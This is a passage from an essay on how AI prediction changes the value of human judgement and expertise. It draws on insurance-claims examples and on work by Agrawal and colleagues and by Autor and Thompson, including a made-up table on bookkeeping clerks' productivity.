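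Now suppose AI predicts perfectly which 100 of 1,000 roofs will fail, 50 in each group. An insurer that can't tell the groups apart should send crews to all 100, at a cost of $100,000, because the average loss of $2,750 exceeds the $1,000 cost of a crew. If a handler works out what each failure would mean to the customer, the insurer sends only 50 crews, for $50,000, and accepts $25,000 of minor losses. The handler's judgement, which was worth nothing before, saves $25,000.

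The result depends on the numbers. If the smaller loss were $1,500 instead of $500, the insurer should send a crew to every roof that will fail, and the handler's judgement would again be worth nothing. In a more formal paper, Agrawal and colleagues find that prediction and judgement support each other only when judgement isn't too difficult. In complicated settings, it matters a great deal whether better prediction lets the firm automate the whole decision.

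It also matters who does the judging. A senior manager could decide once how much each kind of failure matters and put the figures into the software. Agrawal and colleagues accept this in their later book, *Power and Prediction* (2022), where they argue that AI can separate prediction from judgement and so move decisions to different people. Judgement would then be more valuable than ever, but the handlers would do less of it, because managers would do it for them, as in Taylor's planning department.

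### Which tasks the software takes

In *Expertise* (2025), the MIT economists David Autor and Neil Thompson argue that the same kind of software can raise the value of one job and lower that of another, depending on whether it automates the tasks that don't need expertise or the ones that do.

In a made-up example, bookkeeping clerks spend 60% of the week on easy tasks, such as copying invoices and adding columns, and 40% on hard ones, such as finding out why two accounts don't match. An expert clerk produces 100 units of work a week. A less expert clerk is as productive at the easy tasks but only a quarter as productive at the hard ones, so produces 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 70 units.

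| What the software takes over | Expert clerk | Less expert clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 70 |
| The easy tasks | 100 | 25 |
| The hard tasks | 100 | 100 |

In the second row, both clerks spend the whole week on hard tasks, and the expert is worth four times as much as the less expert clerk. Employers will want fewer of the less expert clerks and will pay more for experts. In the third row, expertise makes no difference. More people can do the job, so pay falls and employment can rise.

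Autor and Thompson found this pattern in American occupations over about four decades up to 2018. Accounting clerks mostly lost their simpler tasks, and their pay rose while their numbers fell. Inventory clerks lost more of the tasks that needed expertise, and their pay fell while their numbers grew. The less expert accounting clerks may have had to leave, so the rise in average pay doesn't mean that everyone in the job gained. The data also predate generative AI, which can take over hard tasks that older software couldn't.

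Software could raise or lower the expertise a claims handler needs. If it settles the 57 routine files and leaves the three strange ones to the handler, the job requires more expertise than before. If it prices every roof and the handler only reads the result to customers over the phone, almost anyone could do the job. But Autor and Thompson measure how much a job requires a person to know, not how much it allows them to decide. An insurer could pay an expert very well to investigate the three strange files and still let the software make the final decision.
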